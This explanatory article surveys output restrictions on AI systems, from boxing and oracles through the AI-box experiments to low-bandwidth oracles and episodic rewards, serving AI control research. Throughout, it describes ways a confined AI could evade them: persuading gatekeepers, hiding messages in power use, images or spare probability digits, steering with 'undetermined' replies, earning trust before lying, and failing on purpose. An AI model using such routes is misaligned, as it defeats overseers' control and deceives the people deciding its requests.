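# Restricting what an AI may communicate to the humans who decide on its requests

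## An AI that makes requests and a person who must decide

AI systems that work on people's behalf sometimes need a person's help to continue. A system that repairs software, for example, may need a password it does not have, or an engineer's approval before a change it has written takes effect. A *request* is anything an AI asks a person to grant or approve: a permission, a resource such as money or computing power, a change to software, or the AI's own release from confinement. The *decision-maker* is the person with the authority to grant or refuse the request.

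Requiring a person's consent is a safeguard, but the person deciding often knows little about the request beyond what the AI has written. For example, an AI that maintains a company's servers might ask an engineer for access to the customer database to fix a fault. She could mistakenly grant access that the AI does not need or will misuse, or refuse access that it does need and leave the fault in place. A persuasive message can lead her to make the first mistake without the AI breaking through any technical barrier. This can happen even if the message contains no lies, because an AI that has misdiagnosed the fault can still argue well for its diagnosis.

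Some proposals address this problem by limiting what the AI may communicate to the engineer. An *output restriction* is a limit on the form, length, number or route of the messages an AI may send to people. The idea comes from an older discussion about how to confine an AI.

### Boxing and oracles

*Boxing* means confining an AI so that it can affect the world only through a controlled channel. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, use boxing, containment and confinement interchangeably. Much of their guidance is ordinary computer security, such as disconnecting the machine from the internet, running the AI inside a simulated computer, and adding monitors that shut it down if it behaves oddly. They had reason to worry about security, because other people had found critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years in every major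 product of this kind that they examined.

Even if engineers fixed all of this and built a box with no technical flaw, it would still need an output, because a machine whose results nobody sees is useless. The simplest design with an output is an *oracle*, which Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. That exception is large. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum that hosted much of this discussion, points out that such a system is not causally isolated from the world, since it has a channel for questions and a channel for answers. A person reads an answer, comes to believe something, and then acts, using physical abilities and passwords that the AI lacks. The person might open the box or do something that looks unrelated to releasing the AI. Babcock and colleagues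 warn that the steps that release an AI can seem harmless, especially to non-experts who do not see what plugging in a particular cable would do.

Babcock and colleagues start from the thesis of "basic AI drives", which holds that an advanced AI with almost any goal will tend to develop subgoals such as preserving itself and acquiring resources. Such an AI would have a motive to steer its overseers in this way, so that they think it is safe. Babcock and colleagues allow that the thesis may be false, but suggest that it would still be useful as a rough upper bound on how hard the problem could be.

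Opinions differ on how much an oracle's narrow channel helps. The LessWrong entry takes the pessimistic view that a goal-driven oracle is safe only if its goals are fully compatible with human goals, and that anyone able to build one could build a safe unrestricted AI instead. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom are slightly more hopeful. They think an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Anyone who proposes an output restriction agrees with them at least that a narrower channel limits what a badly motivated AI can do.

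### The AI-box experiments of 2002

People who favoured boxing often said they could simply refuse to let the AI out, whatever it wrote to them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, offered to test this. He announced in a mailing-list message, *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), that he had run the test twice.

Yudkowsky played the AI himself. A second person played the gatekeeper, who had sole power to let the AI out. They talked over a private text channel for at least two hours, and the AI player could continue for as long as the gatekeeper was willing to listen. The gatekeeper could firmly resolve beforehand to refuse, and Yudkowsky would pay him if he held out. Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002 with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean did in July with $20. Both let the AI out. The second game took about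 four hours, according to Yudkowsky (2002), in a reply under the same heading.

On his web page about the tests, Yudkowsky adds that he offered the gatekeepers nothing of real-world value. He also says that tricking a gatekeeper into typing the words that released the AI would not have counted, because the gatekeeper had to decide freely to release it.

The tests have some force against the claim that no words could ever move a resolute person, since a single counterexample refutes it, and here the persuader was a human being with no superhuman abilities. They are close to worthless as a measure of how often persuasion works, because there were only two and Yudkowsky was the persuader in both. He later played three more games, against people who had offered much larger stakes, and won one and lost two, so his overall record is three wins in five.

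The players agreed to keep their conversations secret, so nobody outside the games can tell what persuaded those who gave in. Yudkowsky (2002) explained that readers of a transcript would only conclude that they themselves would not have been convinced. That is probably true, but the secrecy also means that nobody can rule out that players gave in because of tiredness, curiosity or a wish to see the game end in an interesting way.

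The players also selected themselves. Yudkowsky said he would play only against people who advocated boxing as a way to contain a superhuman AI and who said they could not imagine being persuaded. They came from a small group who already took arguments about superhuman AI seriously and who may have been unusually open to more of them. Hal Finney, another member of the list, asked how committed the gatekeepers had been and what consequences they had imagined if they gave in. The only certain consequence was the loss of $10 or $20. Babcock and colleagues call these studies informal, and Yudkowsky labels the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

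The rules that Yudkowsky wrote down after the second game also limit what such games can show about real requests. The AI player supplies the result of any test that the gatekeeper runs. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player may provide one, and both must treat it as genuine. The gatekeeper may not consult real friends and so has only the AI's words to go on, whereas an engineer deciding on a real request can usually open a log file or ask a colleague. And because the gatekeeper's task is to refuse, the game cannot reveal the opposite mistake, refusing a request that should have been approved. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) now provides better evidence on persuasion itself. It reports preregistered experiments with thousands of participants in which AI systems persuaded people more effectively than human experts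 did.

### Kinds of output restriction

In Yudkowsky's experiments, the AI player could communicate with the gatekeeper only by text, but it could write anything, at any length, and answer every objection for hours. A designer can restrict each of these freedoms separately. The table applies the main options to the invented server case.

| What the designer limits | What happens in the server case |
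|---|---|
| Form of the answer | The engineer asks whether the fault lies in the database, and the AI can reply only yes or no. |
| Length | The AI has 50 words in which to make its request. |
| Number of exchanges | The AI sends one message and cannot respond to the engineer's doubts. |
| Subject matter | The AI may describe the fault but may not argue for access or predict what a refusal would cost. |
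| Who reads | A reviewer with no power to grant access reads the message and advises the engineer. |
| Whether the decision-maker reads the AI's own words | A colleague or a second system writes a summary, and the engineer sees only that. |

Limits on form, length and the number of exchanges reduce the quantity of communication, and a computer can enforce them. A limit on subject matter does not reduce the quantity, and somebody has to judge whether each sentence keeps to the permitted subject. For example, "The fault will spread by Friday" both describes the fault and argues for access. A rule about who reads the messages changes whom the AI would have to persuade. Babcock and colleagues see some advantage in this, because only a few people need to deal with a confined AI directly and its developers can screen and train them, but they add that those few could then face extremely clever trickery.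 If the engineer reads only a summary, she no longer depends on the AI's wording, but she does depend on whoever or whatever wrote the summary, and the summariser has still read the original.

Designers can also combine restrictions. One of the strictest arrangements Babcock and colleagues list lets the AI give only a few yes-or-no answers and securely shuffles them before anyone sees them.

All of this assumes that the AI has no other way to reach people. Babcock and colleagues mention two channels that a designer could overlook. An AI might vary its computation so that the graph of its power consumption carries a message, or hide text inside an image it has legitimately produced. A 50-word limit on the official channel would not prevent either.

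### How much a message can carry

The *bandwidth* of a message is how much information it can carry, measured in bits. A message of *n* bits can distinguish 2 to the power *n* possibilities, so if the AI picks its message from a list of *N* equally available ones, the message carries log₂ *N* bits. The scale below uses arithmetic alone, except in the last row, which also needs an estimate of how much information English text contains.

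| Message | Possible messages | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of three answers | 3 | about 1.6 |
| A probability to three figures (0.000 to 0.999) | 1,000 | about 10 |
| A 51-word message in English | about 2³⁰⁰ | a few hundred |

The estimate for English comes from Claude Shannon. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) describes how he asked people to guess a text letter by letter and counted their guesses. Readers guess many letters correctly on the first try, such as the "u" that usually follows "q", and a letter they could have predicted adds little information. Shannon used the counts to estimate that English carries about 1 bit per character, with a lower bound of 0.6 and an upper bound of 1.3. In 1978, Cover and King had people gamble on the next letter of the same text and lowered the upper bound to 1.25. At about six characters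 per word, including spaces, fifty-one words are roughly 300 characters and so carry about 300 bits. Shannon's bounds give a range from about 180 to 400 bits.

That figure holds for text that reads like ordinary English. An AI that wanted to pass a coded message to another machine could instead use arbitrary strings of letters and spaces, which carry up to log₂ 27, or almost 4.8, bits per character. The same 300 characters could then hold more than 1,400 bits, but a human reader would see gibberish and might become suspicious.

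The information an AI conveys adds up over a conversation. Ten yes-or-no answers carry 10 bits, about as much as one probability given to three figures. Strictly limiting the form of each answer therefore achieves little if the AI may answer any number of questions.

Lower bandwidth gives the AI fewer messages to choose from, but the scale does not measure how persuasive those messages are. A single "yes" in reply to "Is it safe to release you?" can settle the matter if the decision-maker trusts the AI, while 300 bits of random letters would convince nobody. When only two answers are possible, people can decide in advance how they will respond to each. They cannot do this for 2³⁰⁰ possible messages, a number with 91 digits, and the AI can search among them for the one that suits this particular reader.

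### The information-loss objection

Severe restrictions disadvantage the people who want work out of the AI. Babcock and colleagues class the shuffled yes-or-no scheme as "heavy containment", which developers have strong theoretical reason to trust even against a superintelligent AI. They doubt that developers would accept it, because anyone who applied it under competition would fall behind. Severe restrictions also hamper the decision itself.

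The *information-loss objection* is that limits on the AI's messages also remove information the decision-maker needs to judge well. A limit on length or form cuts honest explanations as well as misleading ones. If the server AI can reply only yes or no, the engineer may never learn which part of the database is damaged, what the AI has already tried, or whether a narrower permission would be enough. Those details could expose a bad request as easily as they could support a good one. Without them she has to fall back on habit, either refusing good requests along with bad ones or granting both, in which case the restriction protects nobody. How much this matters should depend on what other evidence she has and how much she already knows. *Checkable evidence* is material whose truth the decision-maker can test without trusting the AI that supplied it, such as an error log she can open herself.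 A message just long enough to point her to the right log may help her nearly as much as a long argument. An expert may need only one missing fact, while a newcomer needs the whole explanation. If the objection is right, restrictions will do the most damage to decisions where the AI is the only source of information, and may do so even when they make the AI less persuasive.

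## Answers limited to yes, no or undetermined

An AI that can give only a few fixed replies cannot argue, flatter or bargain, but it may still be useful. *Thinking inside the box*, by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, applies this idea in a procedure for questioning an oracle. The procedure rules out long, undirected conversations. People ask the oracle narrow questions, it replies "yes", "no" or "undetermined", and independent experts check the replies for hidden messages. The questioners should also prefer questions whose answers they can check and whose consequences they can reverse.

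Under these rules, the engineer with the faulty server cannot ask what is wrong and what she should do about it, but she can ask, "Would restarting the database clear the fault?" If the oracle replies "yes", she can restart the database and see whether the fault clears. If the reply was wrong, she has lost a few minutes. "Should I give you a permanent password to the customer records?" can also be answered yes, no or undetermined, but it is a much worse question because she has no quick way to test the answer. If the oracle copies the records, cancelling the password will not undo that. Much of the protection therefore comes from her choice of question, and limiting the oracle's output does not ensure that she chooses well.

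The restriction removes many of an oracle's means of persuasion. Armstrong's later chapter, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes how an unrestricted oracle might manipulate its keepers by promising a world without poverty or disease, guessing each person's weaknesses, or exploiting rivalries inside the institution that runs it. An oracle limited to three answers could do none of this, but the chapter claims only that it would take considerably longer to manipulate people.

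How much useful information is lost depends on how well the engineer can ask questions. Suppose one line in a log of 4,096 lines records the cause of the fault. She asks whether it is in the first half, then repeats the question for whichever half contains it, and after twelve truthful replies she has a single line left. She can then read the details that the oracle could not give her, without having to trust it about what the line contains. A newcomer who does not know that the log exists gets nothing from the same oracle, because it cannot mention the log unprompted.

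### When the oracle gives a probability

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also consider a variant in which the oracle states a probability. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* presents this as a trade-off, in which each answer has more room for a secret message but people need fewer follow-up questions. A probability to three figures carries about 10 bits, compared with 1.6 for a choice among three words. To find the oracle's estimate with yes-or-no questions, the engineer would have to ask whether the chance is above 50%, then whether it is above 75% or 25%, depending on the first answer, and so on. Ten questions would narrow the estimate to about one part in a thousand.

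Most of the extra room in a numerical answer is in the last digits. An engineer will do the same thing whether she hears that a restart has a 0.731 or a 0.738 chance of working. The oracle can therefore set the final digit to anything from 0 to 9 without affecting her decision, which gives it about 3.3 bits for other information. The computer scientist Butler Lampson described a similar trick in ordinary software. A program that handles a customer's confidential data and then writes the bill can hide some of the data in the amount charged, and the owner of the service can read it from a copy of the bill.

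Rounding removes most of this room. If the engineer will restart the server only when the chance of success is above 90%, she can ask whether it is, and the reply needs one bit. A yes-or-no reply is also easier to check. If the oracle says that a restart will work and it fails, the oracle was wrong. A failed restart shows very little about an estimate of 0.7, and she would need a long record of such estimates to judge their accuracy.

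### Many small answers

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concede that people can split a complex question into many yes-or-no questions, which increases the total information again. About 190 replies of "yes", "no" or "undetermined" can carry about 300 bits, as much as a 51-word English message. A team tracing a difficult fault could ask that many questions in a few days.

This arithmetic overstates the danger of a hidden message in two ways. First, the oracle does not choose the questions, and it can give false answers without risking exposure only when nobody can check them. If that were true of one question in ten, it would need about 1,900 questions to send a message that could in theory fit in 190 replies. Second, the message needs a reader who knows the code. The engineer would see only a series of yeses and noes, though another machine with access to the record might be able to decode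 it. Such short answers also make the experts' work harder, because a false "yes" looks exactly like an honest one, and their best check is to find out the true answer for themselves.

In the forum post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Paul Christiano (2010) proposes a use for millions of one-bit answers that takes the risk of hidden messages into account. He imagines that people want to use a hostile superintelligence, which he calls a genie, to prove theorems. Even a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, could contain an encoded threat. A simple program therefore checks the genie's proof and tells the people only whether the genie succeeded, and they reward or punish it accordingly.

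People can still recover the proof from these answers. They ask one genie whether there is a proof one symbol long, then create a new genie and ask about two symbols, and so on until one succeeds. Then they ask whether a proof of that length begins with 0, and if not, with 1, and continue symbol by symbol. This gives them the shortest proof the genies could find, or the alphabetically first if several have that length. A proof of ten million symbols takes tens of millions of questions and yields up to ten million bits, but the genies have almost no influence over which proof people receive. Christiano's argument assumes that each genie cares more about its own reward than about harming people, because a genie willing to fail on purpose could hide the shortest proof and steer the search towards another.

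The scheme is a good reason to judge an arrangement's danger by how many bits the AI is free to choose rather than by the total number of bits. A proof can be checked mechanically, and a fixed rule can single out one proof among many, so the AI can be left with very little freedom. The engineer has no such checker for "Do you need access to the customer database?", so the AI controls the whole bit.

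### Resetting the oracle after each answer

If the danger comes from many answers working together, another remedy is to stop the oracle from connecting them. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed an oracle that answers only yes-or-no questions and that people reset after every answer. Resetting restores the program to its state before the question, so it has no memory of earlier questions or answers.

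An oracle with a memory can use its first hundred answers to gain trust and then give a false one when the stakes are high. It can also keep track of its progress through a coded message. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) describes resetting the oracle as a way to prevent such long-term social engineering, the gradual manipulation of people through the answers to their questions. A forum post, *An AI-in-a-box success model*, adds that resetting erases whatever the AI has worked out about its questioner's psychology.

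The people do remember, however, and their questions can reveal some of what the reset erased from the oracle's memory. When the engineer asks whether the fault lies between lines 1,025 and 2,048, a freshly reset oracle can infer that somebody has probably already ruled out the second half of the log. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that a superintelligent oracle could deduce a great deal from any question, and that people could not tell how much they were giving away. The engineer can reduce this leak by asking for the line number one binary digit at a time, because those twelve questions are the same whatever the earlier answers were.

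Resetting also doesn't change the oracle's goals. If those goals are served by the engineer looking at the wrong line, and the oracle sees the same evidence each time, it may pick the same wrong line after every reset and answer accordingly, without remembering that it did so before. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom think an AI could get around resetting in many ways, and that resetting suits only some kinds of system. Häggström (2018), in *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, concludes that Ord's oracle might still be able to pursue its own ends in principle, but leaves open whether it could in practice.

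The engineer can no longer build on an earlier exchange, so each question has to contain everything the oracle needs to answer it. An expert can write such questions, though slowly. A beginner who would normally learn by asking "and why is that?" is worse off than before.

### Steering people with permitted answers

An oracle could steer people toward its goals through the plain meaning of its answers, without using a secret code. The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge raised this worry about confined AI in 1993. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) quotes his remark that a much faster mind could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free, but still calls the restriction to yes and no a promising strategy.

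Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom admit that limiting an oracle to three fixed answers does not remove the problem. In their example, an oracle could repeatedly reply "undetermined", the most innocuous of the three, on topics of its choosing. Suppose a research institute asks an oracle about hundreds of possible projects and gets clear answers about some fields and "undetermined" about others. The institute will probably fund the fields with clear answers. After a few years the oracle will have influenced what people know and build, and nobody will be able to show that it lied, because "undetermined" is a claim about what the oracle can work out, which outsiders can rarely test.

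An oracle could manipulate people through its answers without any wish to escape. If its designers reward it for answering as many questions as possible, it gains when people stop asking hard ones, and it can discourage them with a string of unhelpful replies. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, also say that oracles in general could manipulate the world through their answers, and they consider this a major concern.

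The oracle can use the same method to make a request. The engineer asks whether the fault lies in the network, and the oracle replies "undetermined". She asks about the disks and then the database, and gets the same reply. Finally she asks, "Could you tell if you had access to the customer records?" and the oracle replies "yes". With four permitted replies, it has asked for access and given a reason. The replies may all be true, in which case she has learned something she needed to know. But if the oracle could have found the fault without the records, it has misled her, and she can't tell from the short replies whether this has happened. A longer explanation might have included a claim she could check, such as which test failed and why.

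Forbidding "undetermined" would not help much, because an oracle that did not know would have to guess, and she would mistake its guesses for findings. Asking a colleague or reading the disk's error reports is safer than relying on the oracle for the step it may have an interest in.

Later proposals keep the fixed answers and change other parts of the design. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) uses longer lists of answers and an episodic reward, given for one answer at a time so that the AI has nothing to gain from later events. Other designs place a separate AI between the oracle and the people to interpret the oracle's answers.

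### Yampolskiy's safe questions

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Roman Yampolskiy (2012) tries to define which questions are safe to ask a confined AI. He ranks ways of communicating with it from unlimited conversation to none at all, and recommends a level in between. His core requirement is that a human could have found the answer without the AI's help. He also considers his example safe because every answer is equally likely beforehand and the answer fits in one bit. Together, these three conditions make a test for whether a question is safe. A group of experts could review each question before anyone asks it.

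Yampolskiy gives the example of a scientist with two possible cures for cancer. Each would take about three years of hard work to develop and test, and she thinks them equally likely to be the one that works. She asks the AI which to try first. Yampolskiy argues that the AI can only speed up her progress, because starting with the wrong one would only delay the cure by three years.

Asking the AI can slow the scientist down, contrary to Yampolskiy's claim. If exactly one of the cures works, she waits three years when she starts with the right one and six when she does not. Tossing a coin gives her an average wait of 4.5 years. An AI that names the right cure with probability *p* gives her an average of 6 − 3*p* years, which is three years if it is always right and six if it knows the answer and always lies. Yampolskiy's argument does show that the damage is limited, since she already risked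 a six-year wait by tossing a coin.

That limit holds only if the sole difference between the two cures is whether they work. If one of them also required a new network of automated laboratories that the AI could later use, the AI would have a reason to recommend it, and people could not detect this from the equal odds of success. Equal odds also make a dishonest answer harder to notice, because people who have no idea which answer is right won't find either one odd, whereas people who are 99% sure of an answer will be surprised by the opposite reply and investigate.

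Requiring that a human could have found the answer also lets people test the AI. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests asking only questions that people could solve given enough time, then checking perhaps a thousand of the answers exhaustively. People must choose which answers to check at random, and only after the AI has given them, since an AI that could recognise a test question might answer it differently. If all thousand prove correct, the share of wrong answers is very probably below 0.3%, however many questions people have asked. This works well against an AI that is often wrong, but if only one of 100,000 answers is a lie, checking 1,000 of them has a 1% chance of finding it.

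The chapter also suggests putting the same question to several different AIs that cannot communicate, on the theory that they are unlikely to choose the same lie. Restricting answers to one bit weakens this safeguard, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer and any two AIs that lie about it will agree.

Few useful questions pass all three parts of the test, as the server case shows.

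| Question | Equally likely answers? | Could a human find it unaided? | One bit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two equally suspect disks should I test first? | Yes | Yes, by testing both | Yes |
| Is line 2,113 of the log the one that shows the fault? | No, the odds are 1 in 4,096 | Yes, by reading the log | Yes |
| What caused the fault? | No | Perhaps, after long work | No |
| Is it safe to give you access to the customer records? | No | No | Yes |

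The question about the disks passes because it concerns only the order of work that the engineer would do anyway. The question about line 2,113 fails on a technicality, which she can fix by asking about half of the log at a time. She most wants to ask "What caused the fault?", but she can approach that only through a series of smaller questions, which brings back the problem that the total information grows with each answer.

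Yampolskiy's protocol also depends on people continuing to follow it. If an AI's one-bit tips keep turning out well, its users have a strong reason to ask for a little more, perhaps two bits or a short explanation. He describes the protocol as verifiably secure against leaks, even if the AI has read its full description, but in his abstract he claims only that it "might delay" harm. In the later *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), including Armstrong and Häggström, call the oracle approach "only moderately promising" and think it would probably work only for a short time. They propose that people practise with chess programs that give advice, some of which are secretly designed to make the player lose.

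An AI's request for more access fails the test even though "yes" or "no" would answer it. The engineer does not start from even odds, because most faults can be fixed without the customer records. She also cannot find the answer by working longer on the server, since whether access is safe depends on what the AI will do with it. And a wrong "yes" does more harm than a delay. If she tests the wrong disk first, she can test the other one tomorrow, but she cannot take back customer records once they have leaked. Under Yampolskiy's rules, she may ask the AI which disk to try first, but she must decide about access on other evidence.

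## Answers chosen from a list vetted in advance

Many useful questions have more than two possible answers, but few enough for a person to read them all. For example, a research institute that can afford only one of five projects needs only the name of the project to fund. Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed the *low-bandwidth oracle* for such questions in 2017 and revised the design in 2018. The oracle may choose its answer only from a short list that people have fixed and vetted in advance.

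### The list and the length limit

Armstrong and O'Rorke pessimistically assume that the oracle acts to maximize its reward and that at least one of its possible outputs would lead a reader to release it. Once free, it could collect far more reward than an honest answer would earn. *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's announcement of the work, compares the task to a cryptography problem in which Alice, the questioner, must get her answer without the oracle passing key information to Eve, an eavesdropper.

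The designers restrict the oracle's output to exclude dangerous messages, rather than trying to change its goals. They can make it choose from a list, *L*, after removing every answer they are not confident is safe. Or they can allow any message shorter than *K* bits, where *K* is their estimate of the length of the shortest dangerous message. If the estimate is right, every message below the limit is safe, including those that nobody has read.

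Inspection works only for small lists. A 5-bit limit allows 32 messages, which a committee could discuss in an afternoon. A 20-bit limit allows about a million, which would take one reviewer almost nine years at one minute per message and 2,000 hours a year. For messages of that length, the designers have to trust *K*.

### Rewarding the oracle for a good choice

The oracle also needs a reason to pick the best answer on the list. For questions that ask it to find the best of several options, Armstrong and O'Rorke use this reward:

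R(*o*) = (|*L*| − r(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1)

Here |*L*| is the number of answers on the list, *o* is the answer the oracle chose, and r(*o*) is that answer's eventual rank. Suppose the institute asks which of its five projects will achieve the most in a year, then ranks all five when the year ends.

| Final rank of the project the oracle named | Reward | Other projects it beat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 of 4 |
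| 2 | 0.75 | 3 of 4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 of 4 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 of 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 of 4 |

An oracle that is unsure of the outcome will name the project with the best average rank, which may not be the most likely winner. Suppose project A is equally likely to come first or last, and project B is certain to come second. Naming A brings an average reward of 0.5 and naming B brings 0.75, so the oracle names B, which cannot win. If the institute wants the most likely winner, it should set the reward at 1 for first place and 0 for any other.

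A harder problem is that the institute can afford only one project. If it funds the one the oracle names, the other four never produce results, so nobody can rank them. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), a paper on rewarding truthful advice, explains that ordinary scoring fails when people always follow the advice and see only the outcome of the action they took, because the advice then determines what they observe.

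Armstrong suggested a way round this in *Contest* (2019), a forum post offering $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle. In his example, the oracle names team A from a million AI safety projects, the funders choose team B at random, and the oracle earns its reward if the funders judge after a year that A did better. This costs two grants instead of a million and gives the oracle the same average reward as the ranking formula. A project ranked second of five beats three of its four rivals, so it wins 75% of comparisons with a random rival, which matches its reward of 0.75 in the table.

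However, the funders know which team the oracle recommended and may favour it without meaning to. An entry in the *Contest* thread avoids this by having the oracle rank a million experiments and send the ranking to a simple program, which picks three at random. People carry out those three before they learn anything about the ranking. Experts then put the three in order, and the oracle scores only if its order matches theirs. The program then reveals the oracle's top ten in random order and deletes the rest. Ten names out of a million still carry about 178 bits, more than half as much as a 51-word message, so this entry makes the test fairer but loses most of the benefit of low bandwidth.

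### Why the reward must be episodic

Under an *episodic reward*, each answer is a separate episode. The oracle receives its whole reward by the end of the episode and answers no other question in the meantime.

Suppose instead that the institute asks a new question every year and the oracle maximizes its total reward over all years. The second-best project this year would build faster computers for future oracles. Naming it lowers the oracle's reward by 0.25 this year, but increases its total reward if the faster computers add more than 0.25 to its later rewards. The oracle could carry out such a plan using only answers from a vetted list. With an episodic reward, the oracle gains nothing from raising later rewards, so it names the best project.

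An episode has to last until people know the ranking, which here takes a year. During that year, the oracle would still benefit from anything that raised its chosen project's ranking, including its own escape. An episodic reward discourages plans that run across several questions but doesn't stop the oracle from giving a single dangerous answer, so the designers also need the list.

A commenter on the *Oracle paper* asked whether the approach assumes that the AI "will play nice". Armstrong replied that the designers give the oracle its goal, so in theory they can make that goal episodic, and can train the oracle in separate episodes if it needs training. His reply is convincing for a goal written directly into a program, but less so for one acquired through training, because an oracle with a hidden long-term goal may give the same answers during training as one without. A participant in the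 *Contest* discussion similarly objected that even if a trait is useful for earning reward, that does not show that training will produce it.

*An AI-in-a-box success model* is more hopeful. It argues that short episodes make training less likely to produce a separate agent with its own goals inside the system. But a reader replied that nobody yet knows how to verify or enforce such a short horizon, and a year is not a short episode.

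### Questions whose answers change the outcome

People read the oracle's answer and act on it before they know whether it was right. Armstrong and O'Rorke therefore look for *top answer preserving* questions, where the answer that would have come first anyway still comes first after people read the oracle's reply, though the order of the other answers may change. For these questions, only the true best answer can earn the full reward.

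"Which of these five regions will have the strongest earthquake next month?" passes because the answer can't affect the earthquakes. One entry in the *Contest* thread works out a reward for a yes-or-no version. The questioners choose a threshold *p*. A "yes" earns the oracle 1/*p* − 1 if the earthquake happens and loses it 1 if not, while a "no" earns nothing. If the oracle estimates the chance of an earthquake as *q*, "yes" earns *q*/*p* − 1 on average, which is positive only when *q* is greater than *p*. With a threshold of 10%, a correct "yes" earns 9 and a wrong one loses 1, so the oracle answers "yes" exactly when its estimate is above 10%.

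The question "Which of these thousand companies will rise most in value this week?" fails if many people hear the answer, because they will buy the shares and push up the price. Armstrong used it to show contestants how to format an entry, adding that the programmer would invest discreetly. Investing discreetly reduces the effect, but the oracle could still favour a tiny company whose price jumps whenever anyone buys. The institute's question fails in the same way if the institute gives all its money to whichever project the oracle names. It comes closer to passing if the named project and its rival get equal grants and the judges do not know which one the oracle named.

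Failures like these are common. According to the survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), predictions influence outcomes whenever they concern people. A question may then have several answers that would each come true if the oracle gave it. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the reply. An answer of 0.1 would scare them off and an answer of 0.9 would attract their money, so either would prove accurate. By choosing which to give, the oracle decides what happens to her company. Heitzig regards this choice as the danger, since an oracle could learn to use it for its own ends.

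A short list still lets the oracle make this choice, but between fewer futures. Heitzig would remove the choice by having the oracle report a range set by a fixed rule. In simple cases, one end of the range is the founder's chance if she gets no answer, and the other is the self-fulfilling figure she would reach by asking repeatedly. If these are 0.5 and 0.1, the oracle tells her "between 0.1 and 0.5". A range is less useful to her than a single number, so Heitzig's method also gives up some information for safety.

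### Splitting a long answer between two oracles

Suppose the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. Armstrong and O'Rorke consider asking one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. The safety of this depends on whether people can check the first half before they ask for the second.

If one of a server's 1,024 settings is wrong, an engineer can sort them into 32 groups of 32 and ask an oracle which group contains it. She resets that group to its standard values. If the fault disappears, she knows the oracle was right, so she rewards it and shuts it down. Then she restores the group's previous values and asks a second oracle which of the 32 settings is to blame. The second oracle's answer cannot affect the first one's reward. Because the engineer has confirmed the first oracle's answer, that oracle could not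 have used the five bits in it for anything else.

Now suppose she can clear the fault only by changing one of 32 settings in one program together with one of 32 in another. There are again 1,024 possibilities, but she cannot test either half alone. Each oracle can therefore supply half of a dangerous answer, and both benefit if she acts on the whole. The designers may have vetted all 64 individual changes without considering the 1,024 pairs. For example, turning off the password check may be harmless on a machine with no network connection, and connecting the machine may be harmless while the password check is on, but doing both lets anyone in.

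Armstrong and O'Rorke conclude that the best questions break down into small parts that people can verify one at a time. Sorting a server's settings into testable groups requires knowing the system, so a newcomer would also get less from the oracle here.

### Estimating the shortest dangerous message

The length limit is only as reliable as the estimate of *K*, and nobody knows how to estimate *K* reliably. An experimenter who found a short message that persuades people would show that *K* is at most the length of that message. But if the experimenter found no shorter one, a more capable AI still might. One entrant in the *Contest* thread proposed asking the oracle how few bits it would need to do serious harm. An oracle that wanted to be allowed longer messages would have a reason to give a large number, and the questioners would have no safe way to check it.

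*K* also depends on who is reading. *An AI-in-a-box success model* points out that an AI that knows a particular person can tailor its message to that person, whereas a message that persuades people in general is likely to be longer. Suppose there are ten arguments for granting access, each takes 30 words, and each convinces a different tenth of engineers. An AI that knows nothing about its reader needs all ten, or 300 words, to be sure of success, while one that knows which argument works on this engineer needs only 30. At about 6 bits per word, *K* falls from 1,800 bits to 180. A limit that designers tested on strangers could therefore be far too high for a colleague whose emails the AI has read. The post recommends telling the AI no more about its operators than it needs for its work, which should help, though the operators' questions also reveal something about them.

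The safe limit also depends on the question. One contestant wanted to ask whether to release another AI that people already believed was safe, and a single bit is enough to do harm there. A limit of 5 bits may be cautious when the engineer is choosing a setting to test but reckless when she is deciding whether to release something, so designers would need a separate *K* for each kind of question.

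Vetting a list avoids the need to estimate *K*, but the oracle can still cause harm by which item it picks. In an entry by a forum user called Wei Dai, people write a list of possible actions, the oracle picks the one with the best consequences, and they carry it out and later reward the oracle according to the results. In response, another participant imagined that a hostile AI was about to appear somewhere else and that one action on the list would stop it. If the hostile AI would give the oracle the maximum reward after taking over, the oracle would choose a different action. A reviewer could find every item on the list harmless, because the harm comes from people not taking the action that would have stopped the hostile AI.

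### What people wanted to ask

Armstrong wanted questions that were both safe and useful, and the entries illustrate how this design could be used. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) divides the $350 prize for the low-bandwidth oracle between William_S and Wei Dai.

William_S suggested using the oracle to find flaws in a plan for building a safe AI. People list possible lines of criticism. The oracle picks one, they pick another at random, and they spend equal time thinking about each. The oracle is rewarded if its choice proves more useful. It contributes no argument, so people have to find the flaw themselves and can judge it on its merits. They may still mistake a clever criticism for an important one, and the oracle will then learn to pick whatever impresses them. Another contestant noticed the same weakness in a similar entry.

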